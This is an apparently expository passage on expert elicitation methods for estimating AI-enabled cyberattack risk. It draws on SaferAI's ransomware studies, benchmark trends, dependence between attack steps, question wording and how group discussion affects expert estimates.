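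SaferAI pooled the groups' answers and estimated a 30–35% chance of success with the models of early 2025 and a 40–65% chance with a model that could solve all of Cybench. These estimates are weak because the table's figures for the three hardest tasks come from five people, three in one group and two in the other, and some participants felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had nudged their answers upwards.

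The reason for the gap between the two groups is more useful than the average. Both groups considered the same narrow step and the same tasks, but they disagreed about what success at a puzzle shows about success at a crime. Splitting the step further wouldn't settle that disagreement, but measuring people's success with and without the model would come closer. This is why the pilot recommends uplift studies and the agency plans its own trial.

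### Nine experts and ten quantities

The study published in December 2025 covered a complete attack. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate how AI would change one scenario, in which a moderately skilled group holds a small company's systems and data to ransom. Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, giving a range and written reasons for each of the 50 estimates. The study followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary on the forum LessWrong, studying this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

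The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the assumed AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that a probability can't exceed 100%, which limits how far estimates can differ, while a count has no such limit. A large workload may also have caused mistakes. One expert apparently didn't notice the baseline for a quantity and gave an estimate for the AI scenario that was a third of it, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

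The breakdown showed which parts of an attack are hardest. Without AI, getting higher access rights inside the network was a bigger obstacle than spreading through it, but with the models of late 2025, spreading became the bigger obstacle. A defender can use this ranking even if the estimate of total damage is wrong by a factor of five, provided the errors affect the two steps about equally.

Human experts were too expensive for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five expert personas. The AI of late 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and appeared to lower it in the other two, espionage by states and ransom attacks on large companies. Part of that decrease arose because the baseline ranges had long upper tails and the simulated experts gave narrower, more even ranges. Removing a long upper tail lowers the mean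 even when the best guess stays the same.

On the one scenario that both panels estimated, the human experts expected a far larger rise in total harm than the simulated ones, in places more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. Murray and co-authors advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The agency should take that advice, but it can still use their list of steps and their reasons.

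### The benchmarks have aged

The December study treated 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench as the best that AI could do in October 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the Cybench score reached 82% by the end of the year, while the median forecast in a survey was 62%.

A score of 82% means about 33 of the 40 tasks. Frog WAF, the hardest task in the pilot, ranks 36th when the tasks are ordered by how long human teams took. Within a year of the pilot, AI had therefore come close to the top of the pilot's scale. Today's models are considerably stronger than those of December 2025, so Cybench almost certainly doesn't meet SaferAI's rule that the best models should score well below the maximum. The 12.5% score on BountyBench came from a system built on OpenAI's o3, which is now several model generations old.

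The curves still give an estimate for a model that solves every task, but they give the same estimate for any two models that do. A regulator comparing a new release with its predecessor needs to be able to tell such models apart. SaferAI is adding other indicators, including cyber ranges and incident records. The agency could instead use the success rate in its trial as the indicator, since human attackers are unlikely to reach 100% soon on a well-defended network.

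### Steps that succeed or fail together

The formula is easy to misuse. Suppose that half of all companies have weak defences and half have strong ones. Against a weak company, each of three steps succeeds 90% of the time, and against a strong one, 10% of the time. On average each step succeeds half the time, so an analyst who multiplies the averages gets

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

But the attack succeeds against 0.9³ = 72.9% of weak companies and 0.1³ = 0.1% of strong ones. The true average is (72.9% + 0.1%) / 2 = 36.5%, almost three times the analyst's figure.

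The formula is correct, but the analyst put the wrong numbers into it. Each probability should assume that the earlier steps succeeded, and each success is evidence that the company is weak. Once a group has got in, there is a 90% chance that the company is weak. The group's chance of succeeding at the second step is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and the same reasoning gives 89% for the third. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives 36.5%.

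Few people do this kind of updating in their heads. An expert who hears "assume the group is already inside" may picture the same average company as before. The facilitator can help by asking what sort of company lets a group like this in before asking about the next step.

AI creates a similar link, because one model can help with several steps. Jackson and colleagues note that a model good at creating malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. SaferAI partly accounts for this by asking for each estimate at a stated level of capability, so the estimates for different steps rise and fall together as the benchmark score changes. It doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although more groups would presumably try an attack that works. Multiplying the separate averages leaves out the case in which the model proves very useful and both numbers rise.

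Assuming independence can also overstate a risk. A group might have two routes into a company, each of which works half the time. If the routes are independent, its chance of getting in is 75%. But if both work against the same careless companies and fail against the rest, the second route adds nothing and the chance is only 50%. The agency's figure of 31% for six attempts has this weakness, because it assumes that a group that has failed five times is as likely to succeed on the sixth attempt as it was on the first.

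Checking every link is laborious, because n quantities have n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five quantities have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Jackson and her co-authors say that most current models of AI risk assume independence, which they think is rarely justified. The statistician can at least ask the panel which two or three links matter most and recalculate the total with those quantities varying together.

### Missing routes and long chains

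A chain describes only the routes that somebody thought of. Jackson and co-authors suggest that many current risk models may in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only a fraction of the ways harm could happen. People easily overlook missing routes once a diagram looks complete. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. When they left out major branches, people barely noticed, including professional mechanics.

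SaferAI's models make no allowance for unlisted routes, a simplification its researchers acknowledge. The agency can estimate a rough allowance from its case files. If a fifth of last year's damaging attacks followed none of the routes in the diagram, the statistician can divide the total by 0.8. This accounts for unusual attacks like those already seen, but not for new kinds that AI might make possible.

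Splitting a risk into too many steps can also make the overall estimate too low. Ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time give a 60% chance of overall success. If cautious experts say 90% for each step, the result drops to 35%, even though each answer is only five points too low. A long chain also treats each failure as final, while real criminals try again or find another way. The same concern applies to Carlsmith's step-by-step argument about AI catastrophe, where slightly cautious estimates at each step would compound.

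Other simplifications push the total up. Murray and colleagues hold defences constant while attackers improve, so their models don't account for companies tightening security after a wave of attacks. These errors may not cancel out.

### Does splitting improve the estimate?

A reader of SaferAI's summary argued that it would be more accurate to describe the new model to cybersecurity experts and ask directly how much damage it would do. Experts who answer the whole question can allow for criminals rushing into a profitable type of attack, or for defenders reacting, whereas a fixed formula includes these effects only if the analyst has built them in. The reader also distrusted easy agreement on narrow questions. If experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about the formula, which the organisers chose.

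SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad one may each have a different scenario in mind. It cited a standard textbook, *Uncertain Judgements*, which points to three studies from 1988 to 1996 that favour splitting broad questions into narrower ones. It also admitted that the studies are old and may not apply to its kind of model, and that it hasn't compared the two approaches itself.

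In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate quantities either directly or by splitting them into parts. Splitting improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but otherwise it often made the estimates worse. This is only indirect evidence, because the participants weren't estimating AI risks, but it fits SaferAI's study, where experts disagreed most about open-ended counts and sums of money. Splitting seems most likely to help with those quantities. An investigator who knows from experience that a probability is around 40% may do better to estimate it directly.

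After the panel has estimated the parts, the facilitator can also ask for the total directly, before showing anyone the calculated result. Suppose the formula gives 31% and the panel's direct median is 15%. The investigators might explain that companies usually fix the weakness after the first few attacks, a response the formula leaves out. The statistician can then add it. If nobody can explain the difference, the deputy director should see both figures.

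### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each circle stands for an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Somebody has to supply the probabilities for each circle, given every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. In the example with weak and strong companies, "quality of defences" would have an arrow to each of the three steps. The network then calculates the 36.5% automatically, so no expert has to work out what an earlier success implies.

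The statistician can also use the network to infer causes from effects. If investigators learn that a group has got into a company, the probability that the company's defences are weak rises from 50% to 90%, and the probabilities of later steps change too. This would make it easier to revise the estimate when one of the agency's triggers occurs.

The simple chain needed three numbers, but the network needs seven: the share of weak companies and two probabilities for each step. A yes-or-no quantity that depends on k others of the same kind needs 2ᵏ probabilities, so three influences require eight and ten require 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, such as attacks that lead to better defences, which then lead to fewer attacks.

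SaferAI uses sparse Bayesian networks, in which each step depends on the one before and on a benchmark score. Touzet and colleagues also discuss copulas, formulas that specify how strongly quantities move together without changing the range of each one. SaferAI decided against copulas because they also need extra estimates, and including a badly estimated link could do more harm than leaving it out. The agency could probably capture much of the dependence with a single shared cause, the quality of a company's defences, which would require four additional numbers.

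### When to stop splitting

A more detailed breakdown makes each question easier to picture, but it also creates more links between quantities, more work for the panel and more chances to leave something out. A sensible rule is to split a quantity only if the panel has better evidence about the parts than about the whole.

The agency shouldn't split the chance of getting in, because its trial measured that step as a whole. It also shouldn't split the chance of shutting systems down if police files record how often groups succeeded from that point but not how they did it. Taking control might be worth splitting if the red team found that the model helps with one part of that step but not with another.

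*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives further reasons to stop dividing a risk into smaller steps. One is that the experts would have to guess which of several methods an attacker will choose, as they usually would for state hackers. Another is that failure at the new step wouldn't stop the attack, or that the new step would count an obstacle that an earlier step already includes.

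Of the six quantities in its table, the agency can take the number of groups, their attempts and the usual damage from its records. Panel members then estimate the three step probabilities without the model and all six quantities with it. Each member makes nine estimates, compared with 50 in SaferAI's study, and has more time to think about each one.

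## Wording questions so that everyone answers the same one

The agency can combine its panel's answers only if all eight members have estimated the same thing. If one investigator takes "getting into the network" to mean stealing a single password and another takes it to mean controlling a server, they may agree completely about how criminals behave and still give very different numbers.

### The clairvoyant test

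Decision analysts check a question by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and the future but has no judgement and won't guess what anyone means. The question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking for an explanation.

The best-known example is the price of wheat. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) points out that a clairvoyant couldn't give "the price of wheat in 1980" without knowing the quantity, kind, date and exchange, and whether to quote the buying or selling price. Its improved version asks for the closing price of 10,000 bushels in Chicago on 30 June 1980. This still doesn't name the kind of wheat, although the exchange's rules would presumably settle it.

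The test checks only whether a question is clear. A question can pass even if no living person has any idea of the answer.

### One question, rewritten

In this invented example, a minister asks the agency, "How likely is a catastrophic AI cyberattack soon?" The statistician rewrites the question one element at a time.

| What the change fixes | New wording | Misreading it removes |
|---|---|---|
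| Event | An attack that shuts down a company's computer systems for ransom | One expert pictures a national power cut, another a theft of customer records |
| Threshold | The systems are down for at least 24 hours | Some experts count an outage that the company fixes before lunch |
| Population | The attackers are a moderately skilled criminal group, able to adapt existing tools but not to find new software flaws | Some think of state hackers, others of bored teenagers |
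| Place | The victim is a company in this country with 50 to 249 employees | Some count victims anywhere in the world |
| Period | The 12 months from 1 March 2027 | "Soon" means next month to one expert and the next decade to another |
| Conditions | The group can use the new model, without extra safeguards, and other AI models stay as they are on 1 March | Some think an "AI cyberattack" is one that an AI system carries out alone, and some assume the agency will require the safeguards |
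| Baseline | The panel answers again for groups that have all their present tools except the new model | Some compare the new model with a world that has no AI at all |
| Unit | How many of 100 such groups | Some give the chance per attempt, others the chance for the whole country |
| Settlement | An attack counts if police or an insurer confirms it by 31 August 2028 | Some include attacks that the victims keep secret |

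The change of unit may matter most. In the previous section's invented figures, each attempt had a 6% chance of success with the model, and each group had a 31% chance of at least one success in a year. If the 50 active groups are independent, at least one will almost certainly succeed that year. Three experts who agreed about everything could therefore answer "how likely" with 6%, 31% and nearly 100%.

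The condition about safeguards prevents a circular estimate. Stael von Holstein and Matheson want experts to estimate only things that the decision-maker doesn't control. If panel members tried to guess whether the agency would require the safeguards, their estimate would depend on the decision it was supposed to inform.

The manual also recommends asking twice when an answer depends heavily on some other event. For example, someone forecasting sales of a new product can give one forecast in case the main competitor launches something similar and another in case it doesn't. The agency's panel does the same with and without the model. The full question now reads:

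> Imagine 100 moderately skilled criminal groups that attack companies in this country. From 1 March 2027 they can use the new model, which has no extra safeguards. Other AI models stay as they are on that date. Within 12 months, how many of the 100 groups will shut down the computer systems of at least one company for 24 hours or more and demand a ransom? The company must have 50 to 249 employees, and police or an insurer must have confirmed the attack by 31 August 2028.

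This is much longer than the minister's version, and it still needs a background sheet to define "moderately skilled". The same groups can't both have the model and lack it, so to answer both versions the clairvoyant would have to know what would have happened as well as what will happen.

### Words that people read as different numbers

Asking for a number out of 100 also stops panel members from answering "unlikely". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public eight statements from US intelligence reports. Each contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and participants gave the range of probabilities they thought was meant. US intelligence agencies have an official range for each phrase, such as 5–20% for "very unlikely".

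The participants' ranges overlapped the official ones by an average of 32% when they saw only the words, and by 66% when the numbers followed in brackets. The measure is strict. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, scores only 53%, because the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together. Putting the official ranges in a linked table or a pop-up helped much less than printing them in the sentence. In an earlier study that Wintle and colleagues cite, people opened such a table only about one time in eight.

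Official probability scales define the same word differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three scales, on which "likely" means 60–90% (NATO), 66–90% (EFSA) and 66–100% (the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change). Experts from different fields could therefore bring different official definitions to the same panel.

The differences are greater for rare events. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how the public understands medical risks. The average probability people assigned to "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies. European Commission guidelines for medicines reserve the word for side effects that occur in 0.01% to 0.1% of patients, so even the lowest average was 70 times the top of the official range.

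Forecasts made in words rather than numbers are also hard to check afterwards. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is difficult to prove wrong, whereas a forecast of a tenfold rise can be checked against damage figures.

### A ransom with two averages

The numbers in a briefing sheet can also be ambiguous. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransom study for *Scalable Delphi*, their simulated experts estimated much lower ransoms than the nine human experts had. The briefing sheet listed a payment rate of 30% and an average payment of $550,000. The question asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks, at five levels of AI capability.

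SaferAI wanted the average among victims who pay, so the intended starting point was $550,000. The nine human experts read it that way. There were two simulated panels, one using GPT-5.1 and the other Claude Opus 4.1, and four of the five personas in each started from the product instead:

30% × $550,000 = $165,000.

The $165,000 figure is the average over all victims, including the 70% who pay nothing. For the least capable AI, the simulated panels' first-round median estimates were $180,000 and $175,000, while the human experts' median was $550,000. The simulated experts had arguably followed the wording more literally than the humans. But if a risk model already multiplies by the 30% payment rate, starting from $165,000 counts that rate twice and cuts the expected ransom per attack to about $50,000.

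Lorenz and Fritz then stated explicitly that the figure applied only to victims who pay. All ten personas now began within 6% of $550,000, and GPT-5.1's panel stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of capability. Opus 4.1's panel also started near $550,000 but rose to 1.7 times the human median for the most capable AI. Its members expected AI to increase ransoms more than the humans expected. Their low starting point before the rewording had hidden this, because it left their first-round median for the most capable AI at $575,000, below the humans' $750,000.

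Discussion didn't correct the error, and in one case made it worse. One Opus persona had understood the question as intended and answered $575,000. It cut its answer to $275,000 after a summary of the group's answers described one estimate as notably higher than the rest. The equivalent GPT-5.1 persona kept its figure and correctly guessed that the others had factored in the chance of payment.

The Opus personas didn't mention the payment rate in their written reasons. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the model's reasoning traces, the working it writes out before answering. Human experts leave no such record, so the agency's facilitator should ask each panel member to restate the question in their own words before answering.

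### Choosing an answer format

For a quantity, such as the number of active criminal groups, Hanea and colleagues recommend asking for percentiles, typically three. The facilitator might ask a panel member for these values:

- a number so low that there is only a 10% chance the truth is below it (the 10th percentile);
- a number that the truth is equally likely to be above or below (the 50th percentile, or median);
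- a number so high that there is only a 10% chance the truth is above it (the 90th percentile).

If an expert gives 20, 40 and 90 as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the 80% interval runs from 20 to 90. Asking for a "best guess" is less precise than asking for the median, because some people give the median and others the single most likely value. The two differ when the range stretches further in one direction, as it does here. SaferAI's formula for the mean uses the most likely value, so a statistician applying it has to ask for that value.

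For events that happen repeatedly, Hanea and her co-authors suggest asking for natural frequencies, such as "how many of 100 attempts". The expert can then give percentiles for that number too. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* also favours quantities that experts might observe directly. An investigator has seen some groups succeed and others fail, but cannot observe a probability. The evidence for this advice is limited, however, and the same paper found little empirical support for almost any choice of method.

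Stael von Holstein and Matheson would normally let experts choose the unit. Someone who thinks about oil in tank cars shouldn't have to convert it into gallons while judging how uncertain the amount is. Police investigators may prefer attacks per month to attacks per year, and the statistician can convert their answers later.

The IDEA protocol asks four questions about each quantity:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
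2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The extremes come first because people who start with a best estimate tend to stay too close to it. The fourth answer lets experts choose a range that feels natural and then say how sure they are of it. The analyst can then adjust the ranges to a common level of confidence. Suppose a panel member gives a lower limit of 20, an upper limit of 90 and a best estimate of 40, and is 60% confident in the range. To get an 80% interval, the analyst multiplies each limit's distance from the best estimate by 80/60. The lower limit becomes 40 − 20 × 80/60, or about 13, and the upper limit becomes 40 + 50 × 80/60, or about 107. This rule of thumb assumes that the expert's uncertainty spreads out evenly.

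### Bounds around a single event

The meaning of a range is less clear when it applies to the probability of an event that can happen only once. Suppose a panel member gives a 20% chance that criminals will use the new model to stop the national payment system before the end of 2027, with bounds of 10% and 40%. Somebody could in principle check a range for the number of criminal groups by counting them. But the payment system will either stop or keep running, and neither outcome shows whether the "true" probability was between 10% and 40%. Because nobody could use such ranges to check the expert's calibration, users of the Classical Model advise against asking for them.

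Users of IDEA and SHELF ask for bounds anyway, because they think doing so improves the best estimate. An expert must imagine how the attack could succeed to justify an upper bound of 40%, and what would stop it to justify a lower bound of 10%. Hanea and colleagues agree that organisers should always ask for bounds, but for one-off events they would use only the best estimate in later calculations. They also admit that the benefit is an "insufficiently tested intuition".

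Bounds are more useful if the expert can say what would change the estimate. In the earlier example about waiting for a test, the panel's figures of 38% and 2% were useful because each depended on something the test could reveal. The facilitator could ask, "What could you learn in the next few months that would most change your answer, and what would your answer be then?"

### One scale for deaths, money and democracy

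Some questions have to cover several kinds of harm at once. In the Delphi study discussed earlier for its high estimates of catastrophe, Saeri and colleagues wanted to compare 24 risks, from toxic content to weapons. A scale based only on deaths would have measured little of the harm from privacy violations or discrimination, so they used five levels of severity and described each level for ten kinds of harm. The table shows the top three levels for three of those kinds.

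| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

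Putting different harms at the same level of the scale treats them as equally bad. "Severe" starts at about 100 casualties or $100 million, which is $1 million per casualty. "Catastrophic" starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. The scale therefore implies two different exchange rates, though Saeri and colleagues propose neither. They acknowledge that the descriptions may not be equivalent and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths.

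The scale also leaves a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". A loss of $50 billion fits neither, so experts had to decide for themselves where to put it. The ten kinds of harm didn't include harm to AI systems, although it was one of the 24 risks. Experts were told to adapt the column on human and civil rights, which many found difficult. The team left those ratings out of its main charts and warned readers not to take the low scores as a sign that the risk is unimportant.

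A combined scale may be worth these drawbacks for ranking very different risks, but not for the agency's purposes. If two panel members both gave a 15% chance of a "severe" attack, one might be thinking of 200 deaths and the other of a $300 million loss, and the statistician couldn't use their shared answer to calculate damage. The agency therefore uses a single threshold in its question, 24 hours without computer systems, and asks about the cost separately.

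### Trying out the questions

Before the main study, Saeri and colleagues asked six experts to think aloud while using the severity scale. This pilot showed that the original $10 billion threshold for a catastrophic loss was too low, because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of "severe" at $10 billion, so losses between the two amounts fit neither category. A reworded question needs another test, and *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) recommends testing elicitation protocols repeatedly as they develop.

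The agency could test its questions on two people who aren't on the panel, one investigator and one non-specialist. Each would describe an attack that only just counts and another that only just doesn't. If their examples show that they disagree about which attacks count, the statistician rewrites the question and tests it again. The rehearsal with simulated experts in the first week may reveal further ambiguities, as it did in the ransom case.

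A pilot should also check whether people can decline to answer. In an elicitation about two flame retardants, experts could mark their confidence as very low but could not say that a question was outside their expertise. According to *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, they considered the difference between low confidence and lack of expertise very important, and thought that misunderstood questions might have influenced the results.

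Precise questions take longer to read, which limits how many a panel can answer. Hanea and colleagues repeat advice that about 20 a day is reasonable. Other organisers have asked many more, but Hanea and colleagues knew of no study of how this affects the quality of the answers. Saeri and colleagues asked for 30 answers about each risk: two on severity, 14 on the vulnerability and responsibility of seven groups, and 14 on industries. An expert who rated all 24 risks would have given 720 answers in the first round, so the team asked people to rate only the risks they knew about. Splitting severity into its ten kinds of harm would have raised the number of answers per risk from 30 to 48.

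The agency's panel has nine quantities to estimate, plus the question about 100 groups, which it answers once for groups with the model and once for groups without it. That makes 11 questions, or 44 numbers in IDEA's format of four numbers per question, and leaves time in a day for practice questions.

### Clear questions that miss what matters

A question can pass the clairvoyant test and still be the wrong one to ask. For example, in the 2025 study of biological risk, the question about matching top virologists on a written test was clear, but the answer turned out to be a poor indicator of epidemic risk.

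Each detail that the statistician fixed also excluded some cases. The agency's question doesn't count attacks on hospitals with more than 249 employees, or data thefts that leave the systems running. It also misses attacks on companies that pay without telling anyone. If a third of all successful groups attack only companies that stay silent, a true figure of 30 groups in 100 would appear as 20. The agency should still require confirmation, because it could never check the panel's answer without it, but it should also ask the investigators separately what share of attacks stays hidden.

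The condition that other AI models stay as they are is harder to defend, since it will almost certainly be false within weeks. But without it, each panel member would have to forecast a year of AI progress, and their disagreements about AI progress would be mixed up with their disagreements about crime. The agency can keep the condition because it already plans to revisit the estimate if criminals gain free access to a similar model.

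The statistician should show the deputy director the exact wording and some invented answers before the panel sees the question. If she would require the safeguards if the answer were 31 groups in 100 and waive them if it were 11, the question is probably useful. If she says she would first need to know about hospitals, the statistician can still add them to the question.

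## Why experts estimate privately before they talk

Once the statistician has settled the wording, the eight panel members give their first answers alone. All four protocols described earlier require this, even though going round the table at a meeting would be the quickest way to get numbers, because averaging the experts' answers improves on a single expert only if they make different mistakes.

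### How many experts a panel is worth

Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity and the analyst averages their answers. The variance of the error in that average is

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Here σ is the typical size of one expert's error (its standard deviation), and σ² is the variance. The correlation between two experts' errors is ρ, which is 0 if one expert's error doesn't help predict another's and 1 if everyone makes the same error. For simplicity, the formula uses one σ for every expert and one ρ for every pair. It follows because the variance of the summed errors contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², and averaging divides that variance by n².

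The bracket equals 1 when ρ is 0, so every extra expert reduces the variance, but it rises to n when ρ is 1, and the panel is then no better than any one of its members. Dividing n by the bracket gives the number of independent experts who would do equally well. For ten experts with ρ = 0.5, that is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Recruiting more people would hardly help, because this number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

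The table applies the formula to the agency's eight members, assuming that each has a typical error of 10 percentage points.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Independent experts the panel is worth | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3.5 points |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 5.5 points |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 7.5 points |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 9.1 points |

Even a correlation of 0.2 costs the agency more than half of its panel.

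Discussion tends to raise the correlation between experts' errors (ρ), but it can also reduce each expert's typical error (σ), because people correct one another's mistakes. If discussion raises ρ from 0.2 to 0.5, each expert's typical error must fall from 10 points to below about 7.3 for the average to become more accurate. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether discussion helps, and the answer depends on how people influence each other.

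### How early talk makes errors alike

The first number mentioned can pull everyone's answer towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. An investigator who opens a meeting with "I'd say about 40%" could easily have the same effect, since colleagues have more reason to take that number seriously than one from a wheel.

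People also defer to status. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022), a review chapter, reports that junior members of a group are often reluctant to contradict senior ones, even though the junior members are often more accurate. Hiding people's identities reduces the pressure to conform but doesn't remove it. In a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard, people conformed to a group even when everyone was anonymous, though significantly less than when they could see the others (described in Becker, 2018, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*).

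A group can go wrong even when its members have sensible reasons for following each other. The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) had people guess in turn which of two urns was in use. Each person heard the earlier guesses and privately saw one ball, which indicated the right urn two times out of three. In most rounds where the early guesses leaned one way, later players followed them whatever their own ball indicated, a pattern called an information cascade. The first two people will both see misleading balls one time in nine, and if the other six then follow them, the eight matching answers reflect only two people's evidence.

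Groups also spend too much time on what everybody already knows. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member has different evidence and the group must share it to find the right answer. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* describes a 2001 experiment by Postmes and colleagues in which groups had to choose the best job candidate. Before discussion, 11% of members picked the right one. After discussion, 22% did in groups that had warmed up by designing a poster together and agreeing on the result, compared with 67% in groups that had warmed up by arguing about a new tax law. The agency's panel could have the same problem if its three professions discuss the red-team report they have all read and never get to the case that only one police investigator has worked on.

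None of these experiments involved professionals estimating a risk, so the effects may differ in size when experts do so. But private first answers are an easy precaution against all four effects, because they record what each expert thought before the effects could occur.

### Seeing other people's numbers

In Dalkey and Helmer's Delphi experiment on atomic bombs, seven experts separately answered five rounds of questions. Their estimates of the number of bombs ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 at the end, so the largest estimate went from 100 times the smallest to about twice. Some of this change was probably learning, because between rounds the organisers gave the experts information they had asked for. Nobody could check the answer, so the experts may have converged on a mistake.

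In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions with known answers, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students were in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everybody's individual answers for another two, and nothing for the rest. They earned money for accuracy but not for agreement.

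When students saw other people's answers, the spread of their estimates shrank sharply, but the error of the group's average barely changed. They also became more confident than on questions where they saw no answers. The true answer now lay closer to the edge of the group's range, and a range had to include about one more estimate at each end to enclose it than when the students worked alone. An agency that treated such a group's close agreement as certainty would be misled.

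The result is easier to interpret with an identity that Lorenz and colleagues call the diversity prediction theorem:

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their average + variance of their estimates.

Suppose the true value is 25%, and two experts estimate 10% and 30%. Their squared errors are 225 and 25, with a mean of 125. This equals the squared error of their average estimate of 20%, which is 25, plus the variance of their estimates, which is 100. If the experts then talk and both settle on 20%, the variance falls to 0 and the mean squared error falls to 25. The experts are now closer to the truth on average, but the panel's average is still off by 5 points, and the range of estimates no longer includes the true value.

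The Zurich students' individual errors also fell, according to a reanalysis by Farrell that Becker cites. Becker calculates that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a modest improvement in the group's average. His own online experiment was larger, with 1,360 people. It included 13 networks of 40 people each, in which everyone had the same number of neighbours. People in these networks estimated things like the calories in a plate of food, saw their neighbours' average answer, and could revise twice. The spread of answers fell by 43%, the average individual's error by 23%, the error of the group's median by 12%, and the error of its mean by 10%.

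The mean improved because people with larger errors tended to change their answers more (a correlation of 0.41), which moved the mean towards the answers of the more accurate members. In other networks, one person had far more connections than anyone else. Those groups improved when that person's first answer was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and got worse when it wasn't.

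These results support letting experts see the group's answers, provided that nobody has much more influence than the rest. They also suggest that one chance to revise gives most of the benefit. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports an experiment with groups of six in which the median individual error on one kind of task, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 in the first round to 10.0 in the second and 9.8 in the third.

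Some of the benefit of a second round comes from thinking again about one's own estimate. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* describes a study by Herzog and Hertwig in which averaging two estimates from the same person improved accuracy by 4.1 percentage points if the person had to consider why the first might be wrong. Averaging the estimates of two different people improved it by 7 points. A study that compares answers before and after discussion without a control group will therefore overstate the benefit of discussion, because a second thought alone would have brought some of the improvement. In a 1973 study by Gustafson and colleagues, people who estimated, talked and estimated again were more accurate than people who worked alone, but Becker points out that those working alone had only one attempt.

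### When conversation helps more than numbers

An open discussion lets people explain their reasoning, but it also lets one person dominate. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) proposes a simple way to predict which effect will be stronger, using φ (phi), the share of the group whose first estimates lie on the same side of the average as the truth. If influence is unrelated to accuracy, φ is roughly the chance that a dominant speaker will pull the group in the right direction.

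Suppose the agency's eight members estimate how many of 100 criminal groups will succeed, and their answers are 5, 8, 10, 10, 12, 15, 30 and 70, which average 20. If the true figure is 12, six members are on the correct side of the average, so φ is 75% and a randomly chosen dominant speaker would probably improve the group's estimate. If the true figure is 35, only two members are on the correct side, and such a speaker would probably make the estimate worse. Becker and colleagues found that exchanging numbers alone has a more consistent effect than discussion, which sometimes does better and sometimes worse.

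The facilitator can't calculate φ without knowing the answer, but the distribution of the first estimates gives a clue. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When most estimates were low and a few were extremely high, groups in which a few people had most of the influence made smaller errors. Groups with equal influence did better when the estimates were spread more evenly.

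This is weaker evidence for letting persuasive people sway the group than it may seem, because the plain average of such lopsided estimates is often far off. The Zurich students' first answers to the murder question had a mean of 838 and a median of 170, and the true number was 198. A persuasive speaker with a typical estimate could therefore improve on the mean. The agency can get much of the same benefit by using the median, without letting the most persuasive member decide.

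Whether face-to-face discussion helps also depends on who is most confident. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* cites a 2021 study of 969 discussions in 211 teams, which found that talking improved accuracy only when the more accurate members were already the more confident ones. That condition may not hold for AI risk. The virologists who forecast Active Site's laboratory trial made the least accurate forecasts, but because they knew the work best, they would have had every reason to speak with authority in a meeting with the superforecasters.

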